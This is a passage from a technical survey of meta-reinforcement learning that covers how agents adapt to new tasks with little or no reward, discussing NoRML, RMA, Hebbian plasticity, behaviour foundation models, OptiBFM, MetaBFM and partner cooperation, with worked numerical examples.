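In the lever game, the agent can adapt because it sees the reward, but it already knows what kinds of machine exist. Learning this can take a lot of experience. *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues, 2021) analyses the case in which tasks differ only in reward. At the start of each episode, one of $M$ reward functions is chosen at random, while the dynamics and the starting distribution stay the same. The agent sees its rewards but not which function they come from, and at first it doesn't know the functions either. In meta-RL terms, the question is how much experience the outer loop needs.

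An ordinary RL algorithm would average the rewards for each action, which is not enough here. On the lever machine, each lever gives an average reward of 0.5 across episodes. The averages would be the same on a second machine where each lever gives a reward at random half the time, but there no strategy can earn more than 5 on average, because past rewards don't predict future ones.

The two machines differ in how rewards within an episode go together. For $M = 2$ equally likely functions that pay 0 or 1, let $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ be the chances that state-action pair $x$ pays under each. Let $p_+(x)$ be their average and $p_-(x)$ half their difference. If $\mu(x,y)$ is the expected product of the rewards for $x$ and $y$ in the same episode, then

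$$\mu(x,y) - p_+(x)\,p_+(y) = p_-(x)\,p_-(y).$$

On the original machine, two pulls of the left lever both pay in half of all episodes, so the left-hand side is $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$. If the agent pulls each lever once, the two pulls never both pay, so the left-hand side is $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$. Therefore $p_-$ is 0.5 for one lever and $-0.5$ for the other. Adding these values to the average of 0.5 and subtracting them from it gives the two possible machines, one where only the left lever pays and one where only the right lever does. On the random machine, all the products are zero.

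The learner therefore needs data on pairs of state-action pairs, and $S$ states and $A$ actions give about $S^2A^2$ of them. For example, ten states and five actions make 50 state-action pairs and 2,500 pairs of those. Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm whose number of episodes grows with $S^2A^2$. They also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least on the order of $S^2A^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\epsilon$ of the best expected return. Some state-action pairs can never occur in the same episode, so no amount of data reveals the reward functions completely. The algorithm still finds a near-optimal policy, because what it can't learn has little effect on the return.

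The number of episodes needed rises steeply with the number of reward functions, $M$. *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for any $M$ that needs on the order of $(SA)^d/\epsilon^2$ episodes, where $d = \min(2M-1, H)$ and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, ignoring factors that depend on $H$, $M$ and the number of possible reward values. The paper also shows that some problems require at least $(SA)^{\Omega(\sqrt{M})}/\epsilon^2$ episodes, where $\Omega(\sqrt{M})$ means an exponent that grows at least as fast as the square root of $M$. Its hard example works like a combination lock. At each step one action is correct, and the reward for a wrong action is decided by a coin toss. The rewards for correct actions also look like coin tosses, and their pattern differs slightly only when every action in the episode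 is correct. The agent therefore has to try almost every sequence, even though it receives a reward at every step.

These are worst cases with short episodes. If the agent stays in one task long enough to visit every state and action many times, and the reward functions are different enough, it can sort its episodes by task and learn each function separately. Meta-RL training is closer to this easier case because it usually keeps the task fixed for a whole trial. Deterministic rewards also help, because the exponent then grows only with the logarithm of $M$.

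### Learning from what an action did

Imagine a robot that always has to run forward, but whose motors may be wired to the wrong joints. Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *NoRML*, observe that the fault shows in the robot's movements, so it should not need rewards to correct for it. MAML needs them anyway, because its update multiplies each action's direction by a return. NoRML (No-Reward Meta Learning) replaces the return with the output of a small neural network, $A_\psi$:

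$$\phi_1 = \phi_0 + \phi_{\text{offset}} + \alpha \sum_t g_t\, A_\psi(x_t).$$

Here $g_t$ is the direction in weight space that makes the action at step $t$ more likely, as in REINFORCE, and $x_t$ is the transition at that step, made up of the state, the action and the next state.

In ordinary RL, the advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Yang and colleagues call $A_\psi$ a learned advantage function, but nobody trains it to match the true advantage. The outer loop, which does have rewards, adjusts $\psi$ so that a single update produces a policy with a high return. Since the network receives the next state as well as the action, it can score an action by its effect. The offset is a learned vector, the same for every task, that separates the weights the agent explores with from the weights it starts to adapt from. (Yang and colleagues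 also print the update with a minus sign before the sum. The choice makes no difference, because the network can learn scores of either sign.)

In the simplest test, a point on a plane has to move from (0, 0) to (1, 0), but the environment rotates all its movements by an unknown angle. If the angle is 90 degrees, an attempt to go right takes the point up. After training, the network $A_\psi$ gives its highest scores to actions that actually moved the point towards (1, 0). The network's weights encode the goal, and the transitions show which actions lead there.

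Yang and colleagues compared NoRML with MAML, which received rewards during adaptation, and with domain randomisation, which trains one fixed policy on many variations. Adaptation used 25 episodes. On the point task, neither NoRML nor MAML got a total reward above about $-1$ without the offset, and adding it raised the total to about $-0.4$. When the reward was the same for every step until the point arrived, MAML did far worse, while NoRML scored about the same as before. In a pole-balancing task with an angle sensor that could be off by up to 10 degrees, the fixed policy failed, while both NoRML and MAML reached the maximum of 500, with NoRML needing less training.

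The third test used a half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with the signals to its two hip joints sometimes swapped. NoRML learned faster than MAML and ended with a higher return, even though only MAML used reward to adapt. NoRML adapted reasonably well from a single episode, whereas MAML needed at least five to do about as well, which Yang and colleagues attribute to MAML's noisy advantage estimates. But there were only two tasks, swapped and not swapped, and telling them apart from one episode is not a hard test. Domain randomisation also reached a similar return, though with a less steady gait.

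### Half a second of walking

NoRML must finish at least one episode before it can adapt, and a legged robot on an unfamiliar surface may fall before then. *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trains a four-legged robot to adapt while it walks. It trains two networks in simulation. The first is a policy that uses information unavailable to a real robot. An encoder compresses 17 numbers describing friction, payload, motor strength and terrain height into an eight-number vector $z_t$, which the policy receives along with the robot's state and previous action. RL trains the encoder and policy together, with a reward for moving forward and penalties for wasted effort, jerky movement and hard impacts.

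The second network learns to estimate $z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. It can do so because the joints do not move exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the load and the ground. This is ordinary supervised learning, since the simulator provides the correct $z_t$. Kumar and colleagues let the network's poor early estimates drive the robot and train the network on the resulting stumbles, so that it does not learn only from flawless walking. On the real robot, the network updates its estimate ten times a second and the policy acts a hundred times a second. Neither network changes its weights or receives a reward.

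In simulated tests with conditions that changed during the episode, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of trials. A policy given the true $z_t$ succeeded in 76.2%, and RMA without its adaptation network in 52.1%. Comparing RMA with the last policy may overstate the benefit of adapting, because that policy had learned to rely on an input it no longer received. A policy trained without $z_t$ from the start succeeded in 62.4%, still well below RMA. Estimating the 17 physical quantities directly, instead of the compressed vector, gave 56.5%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the robot needs only an estimate of how friction and mass should change its movements, not their exact values.

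In real-world tests, the robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing, though its training had included no soft ground or vegetation. It descended a flight of steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials and crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90%. When it first slipped on the oil, parts of the estimated $z_t$ changed. They stayed changed after the robot regained its gait, as expected on a surface that was still slippery. The indoor comparisons used five trials per condition, so a reported success rate of 80% means four successes.

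### Weights that change without an objective

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, adapt a network's weights at test time without any loss function. They use a form of Hebbian learning, in which the strength of a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. After every time step, the weight $w_{ij}$ from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ changes by

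$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(A\, o_i o_j + B\, o_i + C\, o_j + D),$$

where $o_i$ and $o_j$ are the neurons' outputs. Each connection has its own five coefficients, $\eta$, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. An evolutionary search sets them in the outer loop by trying many random variations and moving towards those that earn more reward. The weights themselves start at random in every episode. Only the rules carry over from training, and they have no access to reward.

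Najarro and Risi evolved Hebbian learning rules for a network with 12,288 connections that controls a simulated four-legged robot. They trained it on an intact body and one with a damaged right front leg, then tested it on a body with a damaged left front leg. The robot travelled 452 units on average with the Hebbian network and 68 with a fixed-weight network. On the two training bodies, the fixed-weight network did better, with 1,604 units to 1,051 on the intact body and 1,431 to 1,019 on the damaged one. The Hebbian network has to organise itself afresh each time, which takes 30 to 80 steps, but this may explain only part of the gap. Najarro and Risi also suggest that the Hebbian rules might need longer training because they have five times as many parameters.

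The result for the unseen injury calls for some caution because it comes from the best robots of a single evolutionary run, and Najarro and Risi report that performance on the unseen body varied widely. They suspect that reliable generalisation would require training on many kinds of damage. Their robot adapted using its sensor activity, which differs between injuries. If the task had been to walk backwards, its sensor activity would not have indicated the change, and the same rules would still have made it walk forwards.

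### Twenty-four imagined episodes

NoRML's update is an average over transitions, so it is less reliable with less data. Ada and Ugur's Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes (UMCNP) needs only one real episode from the new task. It reuses NoRML's trained policy and learned advantage function, and adds a model of the dynamics. One network in the model turns each transition $(s, a, s')$ into a vector, and the average of these vectors, $r$, summarises the task. A second network predicts the mean and spread of the next state from $r$ and a new state and action. Ada and Ugur train the model on transitions left over from NoRML's training, with rewards and task parameters removed.

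At test time, the agent plays one episode and computes $r$. It then simulates 24 more episodes, each starting from the real initial state. At each step, the policy chooses an action and the agent feeds the predicted next state back in. NoRML's update runs on all 25 episodes together.

On the rotated-movement task, the adapted agent's total reward was $-1.02$, compared with $-11.49$ for NoRML with the same single episode and $-1.20$ for NoRML with 25 real episodes. An agent that never moved would stay one unit from the goal for all ten steps and score $-10$, so NoRML did worse after updating on one short episode than it would have done by staying still. In the pole-balancing task, Ada and Ugur allowed five transitions, and UMCNP scored 424 out of 500 while NoRML scored 145. With 50 transitions, NoRML improved to 239, still far below UMCNP's 427.

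The gain was less certain on a simulated two-legged walker with random body mass, inertia, friction and joint damping. UMCNP averaged 1,845, NoRML with one episode 1,609 and NoRML with 25 episodes 1,755. Each 95% confidence interval extends more than 300 points either side of the average, and the intervals overlap heavily, so this experiment does not show that any of the three is better.

The imagined episodes add no new evidence about the task. The model's only information about it comes from the one real episode and from what it learned in training about how such tasks vary. The imagined episodes make the update less noisy, which helps when the real episode already contains the information needed to adapt. If the hidden difference were in the reward, neither the real episode nor the 24 imagined ones would contain any evidence of it.

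### When reward is only a convenience

NoRML can adapt to swapped hip joints without reward, but MAML cannot. The task is the same, so the difference must come from the algorithm. Beck and colleagues' finding that most meta-RL agents use reward after training therefore partly reflects which algorithms researchers use.

Simulated benchmarks encourage this because they return a reward automatically at every step, while a real robot has to measure it. The reward used to train RMA includes forward speed and the force of each foot on the ground, but the robot's state contains only its joint positions and velocities, its tilt and whether each foot is touching the ground. Kumar and colleagues would have needed more sensors or estimates to compute the full reward outdoors. Yang and colleagues removed position and speed from the half-cheetah's observations because robots in the field often cannot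 accurately track how far they have gone.

Even when reward is available, it can be of little use. Kumar and colleagues compared RMA with a method that uses rewards from the test environment to search for a good $z$. After collecting 40,000 samples, the reward-based method succeeded in 41.7% of trials, less than the policy with no adaptation. Conditions changed every hundred steps on average, much faster than the method could learn. The comparison favours fast methods by design, although the ground also changes in real environments.

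In some tasks, the agent could work out the reward for itself. In the point-on-a-plane task, the agent observes its own position and the goal is always (1, 0), so a few lines of code could compute a reward from its distance to the goal. Even MAML would then need no outside feedback. The missing reward is a much less serious problem here than in the lever game, where the agent's observations contain no information about what it earned.

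Researchers could test whether a task requires reward for adaptation by training a second agent that never receives reward in its inner loop. On a grid with a hidden goal, like the one in *VariBAD*, this agent would fail unless something else revealed the goal. On tasks with changed dynamics, it might do as well as the first agent. If it did, the first agent's dependence on reward would come from its design, and a better design could remove it.

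### Signals that stand in for reward

NoRML's learned advantage function substitutes for reward, and it works only while its scores agree with the intended goal. Suppose someone moves the point agent's goal from (1, 0) to $(-1, 0)$ after training. The scores still favour movement towards (1, 0). A perfectly adapted agent would reach (1, 0) in one step and stay there, two units from the new goal, for a total reward of $-20$, which is worse than the $-10$ it would get by standing still. UMCNP would need fewer real episodes to adapt, but the agent would still go to (1, 0).

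Following the clicks can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent learned in training that the paying lever clicks, and then meets a machine on which the other lever clicks. Whichever lever it tries first, it ends up pulling the one that pays nothing. Its expected total is 0.5, compared with 5 for an agent that ignores the clicks. If the click is right on a fraction $q$ of machines, following it earns $0.5 + 9q$ on average, so it is worth following if it is right more than half the time. But the agent can't estimate $q$ without seeing some rewards, so it has to assume that the machines are like those in training.

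**Self-supervised losses.** An agent can also train itself at test time on problems whose answers are in its own observations, such as predicting the next state or inferring which action led from one state to another. If a new camera angle or a worn joint has made the agent's representation of its surroundings inaccurate, this training may correct it, which may in turn improve the policy that uses it. But a low prediction error shows only that the agent has learned the dynamics. On the lever machine, an agent could predict the movement of both levers perfectly without knowing which one gives a reward.

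Letting the agent choose its actions to make the loss small would be worse, because a robot that stands still can predict its next state very well. Kumar and colleagues saw a comparable problem in training. When they applied the full penalties for effort and jerky movement from the beginning, the robot learned to stay where it was. They corrected this by starting with small penalties and increasing them gradually. But if a robot adapted by itself after deployment, no one would notice that it had stopped walking.

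Test-time reinforcement learning, a 2025 method for language models, computes rewards by majority vote over the model's own answers, so no one has to provide the true answer. The model answers the same question many times, and the most frequent answer counts as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. An RL algorithm then uses these rewards to update the model's weights.

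This is consistent with the argument about hidden rewards, because the wording of a mathematics question determines its answer, so the question itself describes the task. The model lacks reliability. If it gets a question right 60% of the time, the vote will almost certainly pick the right answer, and training on that answer can raise the 60% towards 100%. But if it is right 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the vote picks the wrong answer, and the same training lowers the 30% towards zero.

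A good average can hide this damage. Suppose a test has 70 questions of the first type and 30 of the second. Before training, the model gets 51 right on average ($70 \times 0.6 + 30 \times 0.3$). If training moves every question all the way to its majority answer, the model gets 70 right, but it always misses the other 30, which it used to get right 30% of the time. With 40 questions of the first type and 60 of the second, the average falls from 42 to 40. The model's agreement with itself rises to 100% in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the damage. In this simplified example, reporting the majority answer without any training gives the same scores of 70 and 40. Training can do better than that only if practice on some questions makes the model better at others.

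The wording of many requests does not determine what a good answer is. Two people may ask for a letter of condolence in the same words, one wanting it brief and the other warm and long. If the model has no other information about them, it receives the same input in both cases, as the agent does with the two lever machines. A vote among its own drafts would favour the style it already produces most often, so both people would get the same kind of letter.

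## Describing the task in advance instead of rewarding the agent

An agent that is told which lever gives rewards can collect all ten without observing any of them. With a task description, an agent in multi-task RL likewise doesn't have to find out what earns reward. *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Peng and Gangwani, 2021) describes a toy problem in which finding this out is costly.

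A point robot starts in the middle of a square. One of the four corners is the goal, and part of the goal's quadrant carries a heavy penalty. A path that hovers over this part of the top-right quadrant earns −58 if the goal is in that quadrant and −20 if it is elsewhere. A robot that doesn't know where its goal is can take this path and learn the location from the penalty. A description of the task gives the robot this information in advance, so it can stay off the path and avoid the penalty when the goal is at the top right.

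### A goal as an input

According to *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), training one agent for many goals dates back to 1993. Horde, a 2011 architecture, learned a separate value function for each goal to estimate the return the agent can expect from each state. In 2015, universal value function approximators (UVFAs) replaced these separate functions with a single network that takes both the state and the goal as input.

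*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) sets out how such an agent trains. Every goal $g$ has its own reward function $r_g$. Each episode starts with a random state and a random goal, which stays fixed until the episode ends. The agent acts according to $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, receives $r_g(s,a)$ at each step and learns

$$Q(s,a,g) = \mathbb{E}[\,G \mid s, a, g\,],$$

the return it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. After training, the policy needs only $s$ and $g$. The reward functions have done their work in the outer loop.

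Most early attempts at a goal fail and earn no reward, which makes training slow. Hindsight relabelling lets the agent learn something from these failures. In Wan and colleagues' example, an agent shoots a hockey puck at a net and misses to the right. The shot would have scored in a net further to the right, so the training program stores it again with that net as the goal and with the reward it would have earned. To do this, the designer needs a rule for checking whether any given state meets any given goal.

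### What a new description must have in common with the old ones

The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that a UVFA can handle a new goal because it exploits similarities between goal descriptions and structure in the corresponding values. Suppose the goals are coordinates in a room. The coordinates (3, 4) and (3, 5) are nearly the same, and so are the routes to them, so a network that has practised reaching one will probably manage the other. Arbitrary goal numbers, like those in the earlier kitchen example, would hide this similarity.

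Even good descriptions fail outside the range the agent trained on. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers a policy on the circle that has always received the true goal and now gets an estimate instead. Before any evidence arrives, the estimate may be (0, 0), the centre of the circle. No training goal was there, so the policy's behaviour is undefined.

The family of goals used in training also limits which tasks a user can specify. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) point out in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that a policy trained to reach arbitrary states cannot accept a reward that assigns graded values to states. For example, a user can ask it to fetch a pan from the cabinet but cannot also ask it to keep away from the stove.

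### Instructions and demonstrations

Language can express such conditions. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) covers agents that navigate by following written directions. Older designs choose the next action from a fixed list, while newer ones generate a sequence of actions, subgoals or reasoning steps. According to the survey, the newer designs naturally support new tasks and unfamiliar places. Their more flexible output makes this possible, but the agent still has to understand the new instruction correctly.

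*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that follows instructions in 3D video games. The agent starts as a Gemini model, which can already interpret text and images. It is then trained further to produce keyboard and mouse commands, mostly on recordings of people playing, paired with text instructions. During play, it receives video frames and the user's instruction, but no score or other hidden information from the game.

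The SIMA Team test the agent on games missing from its gameplay data. One is ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024, recent enough that Gemini has little knowledge of it. Another test uses 50 tasks in Minecraft to see whether the agent can act on the extensive knowledge of the game that Gemini gained from its training text. The SIMA Team report that the agent generalises robustly to unseen environments and substantially closes the gap with human performance across a range of games. "Unseen" should be read with some care, because ASKA has new menus and mechanics but also involves gathering resources, using tools and building, which the agent had practised elsewhere.

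A demonstration can describe a task that is hard to put into words, such as folding an omelette. The policy $\pi(a \mid s, d)$ takes a recording $d$ as input. It can train on pairs of recordings of the same task, where one describes the task and the other supplies the correct actions. No reward is needed at any stage. But a recording does not show which details matter and which happened by chance. If the cook walked round the left side of the table, the robot has to guess from its training tasks whether the right side would have worked as well.

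### Fitting a reward to known features

Behaviour foundation models (BFMs) accept a description in the form of a reward function. Most of them represent a state by a list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(s)$, and approximate the reward as

$$r(s) \approx \phi(s)^\top z,$$

where the task vector $z$ contains one weight per feature. Someone labels a set of states with rewards, and least squares finds the $z$ that fits them best:

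$$z = \Big(\sum_i \phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_i \phi(s_i)\, r_i.$$

Suppose the first feature is 1 if a dish contains chilli and the second is 1 if it contains coriander. An owner rates a dish with only chilli, (1, 0), at 2, a dish with only coriander, (0, 1), at −1, and a dish with both, (1, 1), at 1. The formula turns these ratings into two equations, $2z_1 + z_2 = 3$ and $z_1 + 2z_2 = 0$. Their solution, $z = (2, -1)$, reproduces all three ratings exactly.

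To act on $z$, the agent needs to know which features its behaviour will bring about. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted sums of the features it can expect to encounter:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, s, a, \pi\Big].$$

The expected return is then $\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top z$. If plan A leads to three chilli dishes, one of which also contains coriander, and plan B leads to two chilli dishes without coriander, their feature sums without discounting are (3, 1) and (2, 0). For this owner, plan A is worth 5 and plan B is worth 4. For another owner with $z = (1, -2)$, they are worth 1 and 2, so the robot can work out without cooking anything that it should switch to plan B.

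A BFM learns a family of policies $\pi_z$ by drawing random vectors $z$ during training, treating $\phi(s)^\top z$ as the reward, and improving $\pi_z$ for that reward. "Reward-free" means that the training algorithm generates these rewards itself and nobody supplies a task reward. Touati and colleagues restate a theorem that if the successor features are exact, then for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features, the policy for the $z$ fitted to that reward is optimal.

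Other rewards can only be fitted approximately. An owner might give the same ratings for the single ingredients but rate the combination −2. Least squares then gives $z = (1, -2)$, which predicts 1, −2 and −1 for the three dishes. The robot now prefers the combination to coriander alone, although the owner would rather have coriander alone. A third feature for "both together" would solve this, but the features are set before the owner rates anything. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) proves that, for a given set of features and a broad prior over rewards, acting optimally for the fitted reward is the best the agent can do on average. Improving on that average therefore requires better features.

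Touati and colleagues show that on a ring of twelve positions, with moves to the left and right, two features are enough to reach any position optimally, instead of the more obvious one per position. The two features are the cosine and sine of the position's angle. In their maze, however, the coordinates $(x, y)$ do not work, because a weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ always increases in some direction and so can't peak at a goal in the middle.

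Forward-backward representations learn the features and the predictions together. They start from the successor measure $M^{\pi}$, which records how much discounted time a policy will spend in each part of the state space, and approximate it as a product:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,ds') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\, \rho(ds').$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data. The forward part, $F$, describes where the policy is heading, and the backward part, $B$, describes the states it could reach. To set a task, one averages $r(s)B(s)$ over states to get $z$. To reach a particular state $g$, one sets $z = B(g)$ and needs no reward labels.

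*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this method can in theory represent any reward function, whereas ordinary successor features depend on a predefined set. Touati and colleagues think the difference is smaller than this suggests. In continuous spaces, an exact factorisation needs infinitely many dimensions, and with $d$ dimensions the policies are exactly optimal only for a $d$-dimensional family of rewards.

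### Ten thousand labels and no further training

Researchers usually call this procedure "zero-shot RL" because the agent needs no further planning or learning once someone has specified the reward. Touati and colleagues call the method truly zero-shot if the user supplies the reward as an explicit function, and "few-shot, zero-planning" if the user supplies examples.

In most of their experiments, they used 10,000 labelled states per task as examples. They compared forward-backward representations and ten kinds of successor features on 13 tasks with simulated robots and a maze. Forward-backward representations reached 81% of the score of a standard RL algorithm that trained on the same data with the task's rewards, and 85% on the best of three datasets. The next-best method reached 74%. One reward-free training run could therefore replace many separate ones with a moderate loss in performance.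 However, all the environments were deterministic, and labels take almost no effort to produce in a simulator.

Reward labels can be hard to obtain outside a simulator. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) notes that judging success from a single camera image is difficult and expensive, and that the training data may no longer be available to label. Its method, OptiBFM, collects the labels while the agent acts. After every step, the agent receives a reward and updates its least-squares estimate of $z$, along with a region of vectors that are still plausible. It then picks the policy with the highest predicted return, assuming the most favourable vector in that region is the true one. For example, a robot that has served only chilli so far has a reason to try coriander, because coriander might still earn a high reward.

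Rupf and colleagues tested OptiBFM on three simulated robots with four tasks each. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it matched a policy whose $z$ came from 50,000 labelled states. Grigsby and colleagues later found online inference slightly worse than the standard fit on similar tasks, so OptiBFM may not match it exactly in every setting.

OptiBFM also has a formal guarantee. Apart from logarithmic factors, its expected regret over $n$ episodes, relative to the policy for the true $z$, is at most of order $d\sqrt{n}$, so the bound on average regret per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The proof assumes perfect successor features, a reward that is linear in them apart from random noise, and an exact solution to the optimistic choice at each update. It applies to a version of OptiBFM that changes $z$ only between episodes, and this version learned more slowly in the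 experiments. The guarantee covers new rewards in an environment the model was trained on, but not new dynamics.

OptiBFM relies on reward feedback instead of an advance description of the task, so it most resembles unsupervised meta-RL, in which the agent practises on tasks it makes up itself. The methods in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also keep the dynamics unchanged between training and test. They differ from OptiBFM mainly in the inner loop, where they learn how to turn rewards into behaviour, while OptiBFM uses linear regression.

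| Approach | What training uses | What the agent receives afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned policy | A reward function for each training goal | A goal |
| SIMA 2 | Mostly recorded play with instructions | An instruction |
| Standard BFM | Rewards made up from features | A reward function or labelled states, before it acts |
| OptiBFM | Rewards made up from features | A reward at every step |
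| Unsupervised meta-RL | Rewards for self-made tasks | Rewards while it adapts |

### New rewards and new environments together

Because OptiBFM and meta-RL receive the same information at test time, Grigsby and colleagues could compare them directly. They built a game called ColorGrid, in which the agent moves around a square grid and earns a hidden reward that depends on its current cell. It has to find the best cell and stay there. The agent doesn't see its true position, because a hidden permutation scrambles the cell labels. Movement within a cell looks smooth, but the agent seems to jump to an unrelated place when it crosses a border. A task combines one permutation with one set of rewards, so the researchers could vary the two separately.

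Grigsby and colleagues trained both kinds of agent on data from random behaviour in a 9-by-9 grid and gave them six episodes to adapt. The meta-RL agent, a version of RL², overfitted when it had few training rewards or few permutations, and did well on new tasks only after training on a wide variety of both. With a single permutation, the BFM adapted to any set of rewards, all of which were new to it, including those the meta-RL agent had trained on. With more than one permutation, its performance collapsed. The vector $z$ can represent which cells give rewards, but the way to reach them depends on the permutation. The BFM could not distinguish between permutations, so it learned a compromise that suited none of them. The meta-RL agent was at some disadvantage because it is poorly suited to learning from a fixed dataset, and Grigsby and colleagues call the comparison "slightly unfair".

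Their remedy resembles RMA's adaptation network. A transformer estimates the current dynamics from recent states and actions, and the BFM receives this estimate as part of its state. The transformer learns without reward, by predicting which action led from one state to the next and what the next state's representation will be. With this addition, the BFM could adapt across permutations again, and its results on new tasks improved with more training tasks.

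Grigsby and colleagues also tested the addition on a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in varying wind and gravity. The robot had to imitate recorded motions, so a demonstration served as the task description. The table gives the average error in joint position, where lower is better.

| Model | Familiar conditions | Conditions outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without varied wind and gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
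| Trained with varied wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| The same, estimating dynamics by predicting the next state | 125.3 | 149.3 |
| The same, estimating dynamics by predicting the next state's representation | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Training under varied conditions made the robot more robust outside the training range but less accurate in familiar conditions. The better dynamics estimate recovered about 72% of the lost accuracy (11.2 of 15.5 points) but reduced the error outside the training range by only about 4%. The table gives no spread between training runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

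### One policy with two settings

The full method, MetaBFM, combines a BFM with meta-RL in one policy. The policy trains to maximise

$$(1-\alpha)\, Q_{\text{SF}} + \alpha\, Q_R,$$

where $Q_{\text{SF}}$ is the value according to successor features and $Q_R$ is a second value estimate. $Q_R$ learns from a mixture of rewards, with weight $\beta$ on the task's real reward and $1-\beta$ on a bonus for reaching new states and for finding transitions that the model predicts badly. Training varies both weights and shows them to the policy, so a user can set them afterwards. With $\alpha = \beta = 0$, the agent behaves like a BFM and infers $z$ from the rewards it receives. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, it behaves like an ordinary meta-RL agent. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, it explores.

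In one test, a point had to find a hidden goal in an unknown wind. The training goals covered three quarters of a circle. On new goals in those three quarters, MetaBFM in meta-RL mode nearly matched the meta-RL baseline. On goals in the missing quarter, its BFM mode did far better than the baseline. It was still improving after 20 episodes, although it had trained on trials of only three episodes.

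Results were similar for a simulated walker trained on 10,000 randomly varied bodies and rewarded only for walking forwards. When the reward changed to walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch, the meta-RL agent did not respond, while MetaBFM's BFM mode kept improving. But the BFM mode was noticeably worse than meta-RL at ordinary walking.

On Meta-World, the set of robot-arm tasks, MetaBFM matched meta-RL on the 45 training tasks but almost never succeeded at the five held-out ones, in either mode. Grigsby and colleagues then replaced the rewards in all 50 environments with one for moving the gripper to a hidden target. The BFM mode improved steadily at this, while the other two stayed near chance. But the targets were all near positions that the agent visited when exploring, so the experiment shows that MetaBFM can find a new use for behaviour it already has, not that it can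 learn a new skill. The Meta-World results also come from a single training run.

Someone has to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each new task, and the best choice depends on whether the task resembles those in training. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that choosing them may require validation tasks or a rule for adjusting the settings during use. MetaBFM widens the range of rewards an agent can respond to, but it doesn't make the agent less dependent on receiving them. In these three tests, all the adaptation to new objectives used rewards from the test task.

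### When the description is wrong

A goal-conditioned policy or SIMA 2 can carry out a described task in a home where nobody measures reward. But people still have to specify what they want earlier, during development. A designer writes a reward rule for every training goal, players record hours of instructed play, or someone labels thousands of states.

An agent that is told its task in advance depends on the description being right. Suppose the person who names the paying lever is correct 90% of the time. An agent that always obeys earns 9 over ten pulls on average. If it also sees its rewards, it can switch after one bad pull, and it earns 9.9 on average. Over a hundred pulls, the averages are 90 and 99.9. The obedient agent's average loss per pull never shrinks, because it observes nothing that would reveal a mistake.

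A person can sometimes provide the correction instead. SIMA 2 converses with its user, who can rephrase an instruction after seeing the agent do the wrong thing, but this is also feedback and requires someone to watch. An instruction was enough for the agent to act but not to improve, so when the SIMA Team wanted it to learn new skills in a new game by itself, they had Gemini set the tasks and provide rewards.

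An agent can also use descriptions and rewards together. OptiBFM can start from a few labelled states and keep updating $z$ from the rewards it receives, and Rupf and colleagues found that its early performance rose quickly with the number of labels. But feedback corrects the agent's errors only about what it tries. Suppose that the first owner's rating of 1 for chilli with coriander was mistyped as −2. The fit gives $z = (1, -2)$, and the robot chooses plan B, which is worth 4 to this owner, over plan A, which is worth 5. If it always follows its current best estimate, it serves plain chilli dishes and receives a 2 for each. As these ratings accumulate, $z$ approaches (2, −2.5), which still favours plan B. The robot could keep choosing plan B indefinitely, even with reward feedback at every meal, unless something such as OptiBFM's optimism leads it to try coriander again.

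## Adapting to a partner during play

An agent can learn about its partner from four sources: the reward they earn together, the partner's actions, changes in the state, and messages. For example, a robot cooking with a stranger can use the ratings of its meals, watch what the stranger does, notice that the onions have moved while it was at the sink, or hear a request for a plate. An agent must receive at least one of these kinds of information at test time to adapt to its partner.

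### Matching levers with a stranger

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2021), in *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agents Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, studied a two-player game with five levers. At each of 50 steps, both players pull a lever and earn a reward of 1 if they choose the same one. The partner is a program that repeats a pattern of three pulls, such as 1, 4, 5. The learner is a recurrent network in the style of RL². It trains with a pool of partners and then plays with ten partners outside that pool.

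Charakorn and colleagues trained four versions of the network with different inputs. The table compares each version's average score when playing with unseen partners to the highest expected score for any agent with the same information, assuming the partners' patterns are random.

| What the agent receives | Network's score | Highest expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither its last action nor the last reward | 6.97 | 10 |
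| Its last action | 7.82 | 10 |
| The last reward | 23.64 | 44 |
| Its last action and the last reward | 36.17 | 44 |
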